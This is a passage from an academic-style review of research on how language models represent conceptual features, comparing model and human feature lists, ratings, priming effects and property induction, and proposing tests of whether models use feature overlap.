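The benefits of fine-tuning also carried over between languages. A model fine-tuned on Dutch ratings reached .58 on the English words, and one fine-tuned on English ratings went from .13 to .64 on Dutch words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model fine-tuned on them also improved on actions, from .11 to .35. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions about perception helped much less, and the resulting model was no better than the original on 5 of the 11 scales.

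Ratings of 2,358 words can't have taught the model much about the other 1,572. More likely, GPT-4o-mini already had most of the relevant information, and fine-tuning taught it to turn this information into ratings like people's. The weak transfer from multiple-choice questions fits this explanation, because those questions give no practice with the rating scale.

Wu and colleagues describe the result as a shift towards more "grounded" patterns. But the model is no more grounded in the sensorimotor sense than before, because it received only numbers that people had produced.

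### Free lists for abstract words

*The Grounding Gap* tested 21 models on free listing, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first of its two experiments repeated a German study by Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer (2018), *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts*. Each model had to list, "as spontaneously as possible", four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns in English translation. Each model did this ten times, to match the ten people who responded to each word in the original study.

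They then sorted the answers into four categories, mostly using another model. The example answers for "sympathy" in the instructions illustrate the categories: "hug" (sensorimotor), "friends" (social), "joy" (internal state or emotion) and "sun" (verbal association). Using human coders instead of the model changed the main result by only about .01.

For each noun, the researchers calculated the share of answers in each of four categories. Within each category, they correlated each model's shares with people's across all the nouns, then averaged the four correlations. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, averaged .375, followed by GPT-5.4 at .301, Claude Opus 4.6 at .264 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at .256. Larger models did no better overall, and the models agreed much more with each other than with people.

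The researchers estimated a ceiling of .97, the level at which two groups of people would agree. This may be too high, because ten people giving four answers each provide only 40 answers per word, and the shares would vary noticeably between groups by chance. The second experiment had about 30 people per word and a slightly lower ceiling of .92, calculated directly from individual responses. But even if the true ceiling for the first experiment were .75, the best model would reach only half of it.

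On average, the models also gave a different mix of answers than people did. About 33% of people's answers named internal states or emotions, compared with 14% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Verbal associations made up 26% of people's answers and 45% to 48% of these models'. The models gave roughly as many sensorimotor answers as people did, but often for different words.

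The label "verbal association" may make the models' answers sound more superficial than they are. The category includes both loosely related answers, such as "sun" for "sympathy", and abstract properties that describe the concept. For example, "equality" for "justice" could count as a verbal association, although it is a sensible thing to say about justice.

The second experiment used different instructions and categories. Participants gave five clues to help a partner guess a word, and were told not to write whatever came to mind. For 235 abstract words, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored .370. Agreement was low with both kinds of instruction, so the result doesn't depend on asking for spontaneous associations. Translation is also unlikely to be the main cause of the low agreement, because this study was in English.

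Neither experiment measures whether models and people list the same properties. A model could match people's category shares exactly while naming different emotions, or list many of the same properties and still get a low correlation because its other answers fall into different categories. The results therefore don't show how well feature overlap calculated from the models' lists would match overlap calculated from people's.

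### Concrete words

The second experiment also included 119 concrete words, which are closer to the words in most feature norms. The models' correlations with people ranged from .36 to .53, with Gemini 2.5 Flash highest. *The Grounding Gap* takes the difference between concrete and abstract words as evidence that the problem is specific to abstract words. That seems too strong, since the models were still well below the ceiling of .92 for concrete words. But the models agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other on these words, so there was less sign of a pattern that models share and people don't.

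Hansen and Hebart's GPT-3 lists predicted people's similarity judgments well, which is compatible with these results. A model might list more of an object's uses and fewer of its parts than people do, and its lists could still show that lemons are similar to oranges. GPT-3's lists were also much longer than the five answers per word that *The Grounding Gap* allowed.

### The gap between rating and listing

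The researchers also asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality, to find out whether they lacked the relevant knowledge. The ratings from the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of .76 with people's ratings. The estimated ceiling was .87, so the gap was about .1, compared with about .6 for listing features.

The newest models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did particularly well on the senses, with correlations between .84 and .89. The weakness that Xu and colleagues found in 2023 models has apparently shrunk a lot, though the two studies used different words and scales. Movement remained difficult, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation was only .12 on the one dimension related to movement.

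The rating task included concrete words and more dimensions, so comparing it with the listing task could still be unfair. One appendix therefore restricts both tasks to the 93 words and three categories they share. On average, the 21 models reached 78% of the human ceiling for rating and 32% for listing. The 32% is too low if the ceiling for listing is too high, but lowering that ceiling to .75 would raise the figure only to 41%.

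So a general lack of knowledge about which words involve emotion, the senses or other people can't explain most of the gap. Models could still lack more specific knowledge. A model can rate "justice" high for emotion without having much information about which feelings people connect with it. The movement ratings are also consistent with a real lack of knowledge about actions.

People's lists are incomplete too, so *The semantic richness of abstract concepts* treats these lists as evidence of how people describe concepts. By the same reasoning, a model's list is evidence of which features the model tends to produce.

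### Why do models list different things?

Models may differ from people only in what they mention by default. Asked for only four properties, they might give the most obvious associations and leave out feelings that would appear later in a longer list. They might also treat the task as a request for a correct definition. *The Grounding Gap* tested both ideas on three models by asking for more properties or adding a sentence to the instructions.

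| Instructions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, four properties | .303 | .266 | .259 |
| Eight properties | .315 | .337 | .236 |
| Twelve properties | .320 | .352 | .268 |
| Recall moments of personal experience | .242 | .212 | .159 |
| Write what an ordinary person would associate | .306 | .343 | .302 |

Longer lists helped Claude somewhat, but all three models still listed internal states at about half of people's rate or less. Asking the models to recall personal experiences made agreement worse. These tests rule out the four-property limit and the neutral wording as the main causes, but they don't rule out different defaults in general. A stronger test would be to fine-tune a model on some of the human lists and check whether its lists for other words become more like people's. That approach worked for ratings in the study by Wu and colleagues.

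Instruction training could also have changed what models list. After a model has learned to predict text, companies train it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) argues that this kind of training reduces the diversity of models' concepts. Another appendix to *The Grounding Gap* compares two small models before and after it, using the same format and three examples:

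| Model | Agreement with people | Internal states | Verbal associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, before | .411 | 24% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 4B, after | .369 | 17% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B, before | .453 | 23% | 49% |
| Qwen3 8B, after | .359 | 18% | 44% |

Before instruction training, both models agreed better with people and mentioned more internal states. But they were still far from the human ceiling and gave at least as many verbal associations. So instruction training probably contributes to the gap without being its main cause. The evidence is limited to two small models, and the examples in the prompt also affected the results. Examples chosen to emphasise one category raised the share of answers in that category by 6 to 8 points in the models without instruction training and by 3 to 4 points in the instruction-trained versions.

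Ten samples from one model might lack the variety of answers from ten people, who have had different experiences. One person may connect "freedom" with leaving school and another with a holiday. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found a related problem in word association. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made an important difference, but no model matched the human balance between common and varied responses.

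To test this explanation, *The Grounding Gap* pooled answers from all 21 models, so that each word's list came from several sources. Agreement rose only to .391, so the use of a single model isn't a sufficient explanation. This result may not hold for a more varied group of models, because these 21 already gave similar answers, and many may have trained on much the same text.

Image training doesn't close the gap in feature listing either. The Qwen3 models that handle images agreed slightly less with people than the text-only versions did, by .02 for the smaller pair and .10 for the larger.

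After these tests, the best-supported explanation is that models have much of the relevant information but, for reasons that are still unclear, don't mention it in the same circumstances as people. Writers may mention feelings less often than people have them, which would be another case of reporting bias, but none of the appendices tests this.

Models list few internal states, but they still use emotional language. Vintar and Javoršek (2025) found in *The truth is no diaper* that models' associations to emotional words tended to amplify the emotion and were more predictable than people's. An answer can be emotionally loaded without naming a feeling, as "funeral" would be in response to "grief".

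### Steering a model's list

*The Grounding Gap* also looked for relevant information inside the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. It used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's internal activity into many components, or model-internal features. Ideally, each feature responds to a recognisable kind of content.

They first looked for components in Gemma that become active when it is about to produce a certain kind of word. For each of 425 nouns, they had another model write ten riddle-like sentences ending in that noun. They deleted the final noun, gave the sentences to Gemma and recorded which components were active at the gap. From these, they picked the ones whose activity best matched people's ratings of the 751 nouns in the rating task.

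For most dimensions, the best components correlated with people's ratings at between .6 and .8. Choosing the best of many candidates inflates these correlations, but with 751 nouns, chance would be very unlikely to produce values this high. Some components matched people's ratings better than the model's own explicit ratings did.

The components were less general than the dimension names suggest. One that tracked sensory ratings responded mainly to food, and one that tracked social ratings responded mainly to words about family. A component that mainly detects food can match sensory ratings fairly well without representing sensory experience in general, like the probe for wings that only detects birds.

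The researchers then steered the smaller model by keeping one component highly active while the model listed properties. A component for internal states raised the share of answers about internal states by 9.4 points, and one for social content raised the share of social answers by 14.7 points. The components for the senses and for movement each raised the share of sensorimotor answers by about 5 points.

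These changes show that the components can affect what the model lists, but not that the model relies on them when nobody interferes, because the researchers set the components' activity to unusually high levels. The researchers regard steering as a check that they had labelled the components sensibly, and note that it doesn't close the gap between the model and people.

### Does a model's answer depend on the task?

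If rating and listing give such different results, a model's similarities between concepts might also change with the task. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with GPT-3 and other early models. They used 15 reptiles and amphibians, such as a turtle and a cobra, and 15 tools, such as a hammer and a saw. They worked out the similarities between these 30 concepts from three tasks:

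- **Features.** People or the model listed features, then verified which of them were true of each concept. The researchers calculated similarity from feature overlap.
- **Triplets.** People or the model chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third.
- **Pair ratings.** People or the model rated the similarity of every pair from 1 to 7.

The next table shows how much of the variation in distances from one task the distances from another could explain.

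| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triplets | 96% | 72% |
| Features and pair ratings | 84% | Less than 50% |
| Triplets and pair ratings | 72% | Less than 50% |

The human figures are impressive because the feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other judgments came from Americans about 20 years later. Suresh and colleagues concluded that people have a stable core of conceptual knowledge that GPT-3 may lack, because a language model's representation of a word depends on the surrounding text.

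Their numbers suggest, more narrowly, that GPT-3 was bad at using a seven-point scale, because most of the inconsistency came from the pair ratings. GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a similar problem before fine-tuning. GPT-3's features and triplets agreed at 72%, the same level as people's triplets and pair ratings, and its features explained 89% of the variation in distances computed from people's features. The human pair ratings are also less noisy than one model's answers because they are averaged over ten people.

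High agreement is easier to get with these concepts, because any method that separates reptiles from tools will reproduce much of the structure. GPT-3's verified features seem mostly to separate these two categories. GPT-3 answered "yes" for 45% of all concept–feature pairs, so the average feature applied to 13 or 14 of the 30 concepts, nearly as many as each category contained. A harder test would check whether the tasks agree within a category, for example on whether a gecko is closer to a toad or to a cobra.

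Some newer evidence suggests the problem is smaller in later models. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations from LLaMA3-70B, a text model from Meta, to predict people's similarity judgments, categories and ratings of things on particular features. The representations predicted similarity better than older word embeddings did, though they diverged from people's judgments on visual dimensions. So a single set of representations can support several tasks. But the study did not test the model on all three of Suresh and colleagues' tasks, so it doesn't show that a current model's own answers would be consistent across them.

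Models may also favour a different kind of similarity than people do. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compared people and models on triplets and looked at examples where they disagreed. People sometimes matched "cat" with "meow", while the models more often matched it with "rat", which is also an animal. The examples are few, but they contrast with the listing results, where models gave more verbal associations than people did. A model that lists many associations for a word may therefore still judge similarity mainly by category.

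## What would show that a model uses feature overlap?

A model that judges a lemon more similar to an orange than to a canary might be comparing features, or it might be relying only on category or text statistics. Researchers can test whether feature overlap predicts the model's judgements across many word pairs after controlling for category and text statistics. They can also change the features and check whether the model's behaviour changes too.

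### Subtracting the other explanations

A test based on subtraction would go like this:

1. Choose a few hundred word pairs with a wide range of feature overlap.
2. Compute the overlap from norms that people wrote without a model's help.
3. Measure the model's response to each pair. This could be a similarity rating, or how much one word raises the probability of the other.
4. For the same pairs, measure how similar the words are in text statistics, how strongly people associate them and how close they are in a hierarchy of categories such as WordNet.
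5. Remove whatever these measures explain and check whether feature overlap still predicts the model's response.

The partial correlation formula that Fernandino and Conant used on human priming can do the last step. Suppose the model's scores correlate at .50 with overlap and .60 with text statistics, and overlap and text statistics correlate at .70. (These numbers are invented.) The formula gives:

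(.50 − .60 × .70) ÷ √((1 − .36) × (1 − .49)) = .08 ÷ .57 = .14

Controlling for text statistics removes most of the original .50 correlation between feature overlap and the model's scores. Text statistics would still correlate at .40 with the model's scores after controlling for overlap. With several controls, the researcher uses regression to predict the model's scores from all the controls, does the same for overlap, and then correlates the two sets of prediction errors.

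A correlation of .14 would be fairly weak evidence. With 200 pairs it would only just reach the usual threshold for significance, and pairs that reuse the same words provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs. The result also depends on the quality of the text measure. If a better measure correlated at .70 with the model's scores instead of .60, and still at .70 with overlap, the remaining correlation would be .02. A small remaining correlation may therefore only mean that the text measure was poor. This is a risk with GloVe, since probes recover much more feature information from newer text models.

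### Should researchers control for text statistics at all?

A text-only model learns about feature overlap through text statistics, so the two are not rival explanations. Controlling for text statistics can therefore remove much of the effect that the test is meant to detect.

But without the control, a program that only compared contexts, and never represented any feature separately, would pass the test. Even for a text-only model, comparing features differs from comparing contexts in at least one way that researchers can test. If a model represents "yellow" separately and uses it, changing that one feature should affect lemon's similarity to canaries and bananas but have little or no effect on its similarity to limes.

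The correlation test gives evidence that a model uses feature overlap if overlap still predicts the model's scores after a good control for text statistics. A null result is less informative, because the model may still be using overlap that it learned from text.

Controlling for how often two words appear together is safer than controlling for how similar their contexts are. A model can learn from separate sentences that two things share a feature, so controlling for context similarity may also remove the effect of feature overlap. Controlling for category raises the same problem, because having wings, feathers and a beak is much of what makes something a bird.

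### Word pairs that separate the explanations

Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing pairs for which the explanations make different predictions. The next table compares four words with *pram*.

| Compared with *pram* | Shared features | Appears in the same texts |
|---|---|---|
| Pushchair | Many | Often |
| Wheelbarrow | Several, such as wheels and handles | Rarely |
| Nappy | Hardly any | Often |
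| Volcano | Hardly any | Rarely |

A model that relies on feature overlap should rate "pram" as more similar to "wheelbarrow" than to "nappy", while a model that relies on which words appear in the same texts should do the opposite. The question has to be about similarity, because a model asked which word goes with "pram" should choose "nappy" whether or not it has learned that prams and wheelbarrows both have wheels.

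A real test would need dozens of such sets, with measured scores for both columns. Even then, it wouldn't perfectly separate feature overlap from shared contexts, because any feature that people write about will leave some shared contexts. For example, people push both prams and wheelbarrows, so "push the" occurs before both words. Prams and wheelbarrows are also arguably both vehicles, so the test would need other pairs, such as lemon and canary, to rule out shared category as the explanation.

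*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested whether models give a property a higher probability after the name of something that has it than after the name of something similar that doesn't. Misra and colleagues used three measures of similarity to choose the second name. For "has striped patterns", the first name was the zebra, and the most similar animal without stripes was the horse according to WordNet, the deer according to feature overlap and the giraffe according to GloVe. Overlap was the number of features two concepts share divided by the number that at least one of them has. The features came from the CSLB norms, which Misra and colleagues first filled in by hand because participants had listed "can breathe" for only 6 of 152 animals.

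The 22 models, all from 2022 or earlier, did well when the wrong concept was a random one and much worse when it was similar to the right one. The best score against similar concepts was 76%, only slightly above the worst score against random ones (71%). The choice of similarity measure made little difference.

Models confuse things with overlapping features, but no more than they confuse things that are close in category or in text. This is hard to interpret because an animal that is close to a zebra on one measure is usually fairly close on the others. Analyzing the cases where the measures differ most would be more informative.

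### Priming tests on models

Priming gives researchers a way to measure a model's response without asking for a rating. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, adapted it for BERT, which can predict a missing word from the words around it. They put either "airplane" or "table" in front of a sentence such as "I want to become a ___" and compared the probability of "pilot" in the two cases:

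priming = log₂(probability after the related word ÷ probability after the unrelated word)

The result is in bits. One bit means that "pilot" is twice as probable after "airplane" as after "table".

In a test using 2,112 sets of words from the Semantic Priming Project, there was clear priming when the sentence gave little information about the missing word. In these cases, priming was largest for synonyms, opposites and members of the same category, such as bed and sofa, and smaller for pairs such as leaf and tree or bell and ring.

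Feature overlap could produce this pattern, since a bed has more in common with a sofa than a leaf has with a tree. But Misra and colleagues point out that synonyms, opposites and category members may occur together more often in BERT's training text, which the study did not control for. In addition, all the related pairs came from association norms.

Researchers could run a stricter version with existing data. They would check whether Buchanan and colleagues' overlap scores for pairs from the same project predict how much priming BERT shows, after controlling for association and text statistics. But many of those scores are zero, so newly chosen pairs would be better.

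The sentences also need to be chosen carefully, because when a sentence strongly suggested one word, a related prime often made that word less likely. In a list of breakfast foods with a gap between eggs and toast, the larger BERT model gave "bacon" a probability of .78 when the prime was "meteorite", but when the prime was "pork", "bacon" wasn't among the five most likely words. A test of feature overlap that used sentences like this could easily find the opposite of priming.

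Michaelov and Bergen (2022), in *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models*, looked at words that make no sense in a sentence. For example, neither "tail" nor "tyre" makes sense in place of "dog" in a sentence about someone walking her dog in the park, but brain responses suggest that people process "tail" more easily. One explanation is that readers predict "dog", which partly activates its features and makes any word that shares them easier to process.

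Michaelov and Bergen ran the sentences from three such experiments through eight language models, including BERT and GPT-2. In nearly every case, the models gave the related word a higher probability than the unrelated one. A system that only predicts words can therefore produce the effect without a separate mechanism for association.

But this doesn't show that the models predicted "tail" because of shared features. A tail is part of a dog, and the two words often appear together. In another sentence, a commuter drives to work in her "brakes" or her "poetry". Brakes share few features with a car, but people often mention the two together. A better comparison would be "brakes" against "wheelbarrow", since a wheelbarrow shares several features with a car but is seldom mentioned with one.

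*Semantic Priming in GPT* (Colombi and Strapparava, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini on 250 words, each paired with a related and an unrelated prime. The related primes were deliberately the most common associates, so the test can't separate feature overlap from association. In the paper's example, a Ferrari finishes six places ___ the Mercedes, the target is "above", and the prime before the sentence is either "below" or "postage". "Below" fits the gap just as well, which could have weakened the priming effect.

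The target's probability was also missing in 40% of trials. Priming was significant for the 127 words with both probabilities, but not after the researchers estimated the missing values. The complete cases seem more reliable. The program could retrieve only the 15 most likely alternatives at each step, so GPT-4o mini probably gave many of the missing words a low probability. Estimating those values from the rest would hide cases in which an unrelated prime made the target unlikely.

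So models do show something like priming, but none of the three studies isolates feature overlap.

### Teaching a model a new property

Another approach is to teach a model that one thing has an unfamiliar property and see which other things it extends the property to. If people hear that robins have sesamoid bones, they expect sparrows to have them too, but are much less sure about whales. If the property is invented, the model can't have memorised the answer. *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models* found that language models also tend to extend new properties to members of the same category.

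The wording has to stay the same across items. According to *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026), people extend a property to a new bear most readily when they hear that "all bears" have it, less readily when they hear that "bears" have it, and least readily when they hear that "some bears" have it.

*COMPS* includes a related test with invented things instead of invented properties. A model is given a sentence saying that a wug is a robin, and the researchers check whether it then rates "can fly" as more likely for the wug than if the wug had been a penguin. On average, the models chose correctly 69% of the time. Accuracy fell to 59% when a sentence about a second invented animal, such as a dax that is a penguin, came before the one about the wug. It fell to 47%, about chance, when the extra sentence came between the one about the wug and the property being tested.

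The larger models that read from left to right did particularly badly in this last case, and one with 6 billion parameters scored 26 points below chance. They seem to have linked the property to whichever animal came last. *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald, 2024) found that adding examples and instructions can help, but not consistently. These models are old, and current ones would probably do much better. In a test of feature overlap, a model can give the right answer by linking "robin" to "fly" without working out anything about the wug.

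### Category or similarity?

In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tried to separate the effects of category membership and similarity. They asked four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters questions such as whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are. For each measure of similarity, they used 4,032 pairs, which included similar and dissimilar members of a category and similar and dissimilar non-members. On one measure, for example, a bee is more similar to birds in general (.92) than a penguin is (.82).

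Both category and similarity affected the answers. On average, the models favoured "yes" for members and "no" for nearly all groups of non-members, but "yes" was more likely in both cases when the two things were similar.

Rodriguez and colleagues compared the models' answers with two measures of similarity. The answers correlated at .26 to .42 with similarity in text-based embeddings, and at .59 to .68 with similarity derived from people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. This difference does not by itself show that the models use something closer to feature overlap than to text statistics, because the researchers represented "bird" in the second measure by averaging the individual birds, which builds category membership into the similarity score. They also used each measure to choose its own non-members, so the two sets of correlations come from different pairs.

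They then looked for the part of each model's internal activity that produces the answer. They ran each model on two questions, such as one about birds and robins and one about birds and orchids, and copied part of the activity from the first run into the second. If that part carries the information that a robin is a bird, the answer about orchids should change from "no" to "yes".

With the measure based on people's choices, the best swaps had the expected effect 80% to 85% of the time. That rate fell to 63% to 67% for pairs where category and similarity conflicted, such as penguins and bees. With the text-based measure, the drop was only about 3 to 5 points. So the same activity carried information about both category and similarity.

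Changing the models' activity changed their answers, which is good evidence that they use similarity and don't just contain it. But neither measure of similarity came from feature norms. A follow-up could measure feature overlap instead and test only non-members of the category, to see whether the models extend "daxable" from birds to bats more readily than to animals that share fewer features with birds.

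### Categories made only of shared features

Real words always have associations from past use, so *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova et al., 2026) uses eight invented things, with names such as "bisder" and "ruper", and meaningless properties such as "chubbles bragely". The things form groups within larger groups, but no sentence names a group. Things belong together only because they share more properties with each other than with things outside their group.

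The researchers mixed sentences about these things into the ordinary training text of two language model families, Pythia and OLMo 2, so that they made up about 2% to 4% of the text. They also taught the models one extra property of a single thing and checked whether the models became likely to attribute it to that thing's closest relative too. For comparison, they measured how far properties spread from things in other groups.

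Properties spread more within a group than between groups. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, this difference disappeared. They had put all the things and properties at each level into the same passage, in random order, so members of a group appeared together no more often than other things did. The shared properties must therefore have caused the difference.

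This is the most direct evidence so far that a language model can use feature overlap, because the researchers controlled the overlap. It also suggests that grounding isn't necessary, because nobody has ever perceived a ruper, whereas a model's knowledge of lemons comes indirectly from people who have tasted them. A proponent of grounding could reply that "chubbles bragely" is only a string of letters, so the models learned about overlapping strings, not features. This seems right about where the information came from, but it doesn't change how the models used it.

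The experiment doesn't settle the dispute about text statistics, because for a language model a shared property is a shared context, since the same words follow both names. The design also can't separate the effect of overlap from that of category, because each group is made up of the things that share the most properties. A revised design could give one thing from each of two distant groups a shared property, such as the yellow of lemons and canaries, and test whether the model then generalizes new properties from one to the other.

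The effect may also be weaker in larger models. With the same amount of invented text, it shrank from the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) to the largest (2.8 billion), and OLMo 2 showed the same pattern between 1 and 7 billion. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise each fact quickly and so rely less on what things share. The larger Pythia models did learn the individual facts faster, which supports this explanation. But models trained on more ordinary text beforehand generally showed a stronger effect. Leading models are much larger and trained on far more text, so it's hard to say what the same experiment would find with them.

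Context can also change which overlap matters. When the prompt grouped the invented things differently from the training text and gave enough examples, the models used the prompt's grouping. A test that finds no effect of overlap with one prompt could therefore find an effect with a different prompt.

### Changing one feature inside a model

If a model uses a feature, altering the model's representation of that feature should predictably change its judgments. Steering Gemma's lists showed that internal components can affect which properties a model writes down, but it didn't test whether they affect the model's similarity judgments.

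Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, came closer by changing the embedding of a single word. They first found directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly. For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, scaled the differences to equal length, and averaged them. The positions of 301 words along these directions correlated with people's ratings, with correlations between .3 and .7.

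They then moved a word along one direction and asked the model about a different scale. For example, they might make "winter" more beautiful and check whether the model became more likely to call it kind. The side effects were larger when the two scales' directions had a higher cosine similarity. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, the effects reached about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales. They were smaller in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions but followed the same pattern, as did the results for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

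So the position of a word's embedding does affect what the model writes about the word. But scales such as kind–cruel are mostly about general impressions, not particular features such as having wings, and the researchers didn't measure the similarity between two things. Their method could be adapted like this:

1. Find a direction for "yellow" by comparing yellow things with similar things of other colours, such as bananas with plums and daffodils with bluebells. Leave out lemons and canaries.
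2. Move "lemon" away from yellow.
3. Ask the model what colour lemons are and how similar they are to canaries, robins and limes.
4. Repeat this with a shift of the same size in an unrelated direction.

If the model uses colour to judge similarity, lemons should become less similar to canaries, and their similarity to robins should change less. If only the answer about colour changes, the model has the information but doesn't use it for this comparison. The model would then resemble the blind participants who knew the colours of fruit but did not seem to group fruit by colour.

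The main difficulty is side effects. Moving "lemon" away from yellow might also make it less sour or less bright, and either change could affect its similarity to other things. The researcher would have to measure these changes and show that they don't explain the result. Making the directions independent of one another might reduce the side effects, but it can also weaken the match with people's ratings, which fell by about 20% when Kozlowski and colleagues applied a transformation designed to do this. Some of the connections between features apparently reflect how people think about them.

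### Comparing text-only and visually trained models

Researchers can also test what images add by comparing models trained with and without them. Merkx, Frank and Ernestus (2022), in *Seeing the advantage*, trained a network to match about 123,000 photographs with their captions, and took word embeddings from the part that processes the captions. They compared these with embeddings from word2vec, FastText and GloVe, using versions trained on the captions alone and versions trained on 100 to 840 billion words.

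Similarity in the image-trained embeddings predicted people's response times in the Semantic Priming Project better than similarity in any of the embeddings trained only on the captions. It also improved predictions that already used both the caption-trained embeddings and the ones trained on billions of words. Adding the image-trained embeddings also improved predictions of people's similarity ratings, especially for concrete words, but they did poorly on rare words.

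Merkx and colleagues conclude that even larger amounts of text or more complex models could never fully capture what people know about words. Their comparison with three older kinds of embedding is too narrow to support that conclusion. The image-trained network also differed from the text models in its design and training task, so the photographs may not explain its whole advantage. Training the same network with the captions attached to the wrong photographs would help separate the effect of the photographs from that of the design and task.

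Their results show how well embeddings predict people's behaviour, not whether a model uses feature overlap. One could add feature overlap to their analysis as a predictor. If the image-trained embeddings then stopped improving the predictions, the photographs probably contributed the kind of information people write in feature lists. If the embeddings still helped, the photographs contributed something the lists leave out.

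Jones and colleagues compared ImageBind with GPT-2, which learned only from text. They tested whether each model's representation of a sentence about an eagle in the sky was closer to "The eagle's wings were outstretched" than to "The eagle's wings were folded". ImageBind's representations showed the expected difference for shape, while GPT-2's showed none for any kind of feature.

The difference between the two models was not statistically reliable, though it looks like a benefit of training on images. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the researchers used the average of its final layer, which is often a poor source of information about meaning. A fairer comparison would use a newer text-only model and an earlier layer.

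People took about 47 milliseconds longer to respond when a picture didn't match what the sentence implied. ImageBind's similarity scores predicted some of the variation in response times and GPT-2's did not, but neither model's scores accounted for the delay. So even a model trained on images may handle these features differently from people.

### How to interpret each result

The next table shows what each result would mean for the three claims about a model.

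| Result | Contains feature information? | Uses feature overlap? | Is grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe detects features in new concepts, including within a category | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| The model's similarities match feature overlap, but nothing remains after controlling for text statistics | Possibly | Unknown, since the control may remove overlap learned from text | Unknown |
| Some of the match remains after good controls for text statistics, association and category | Probably | Probably | Unknown |
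| A new property spreads further between things that share more features, with category and co-occurrence held constant | Yes | Yes, in that task | Unknown |
| Changing one feature inside the model changes similarity mainly for pairs that share it | Yes | Yes, in that task | Unknown |
| Adding images to otherwise identical training improves the match with people | Possibly | Unknown | Some evidence of a link to vision in the image-trained model, but none for the text-only one |
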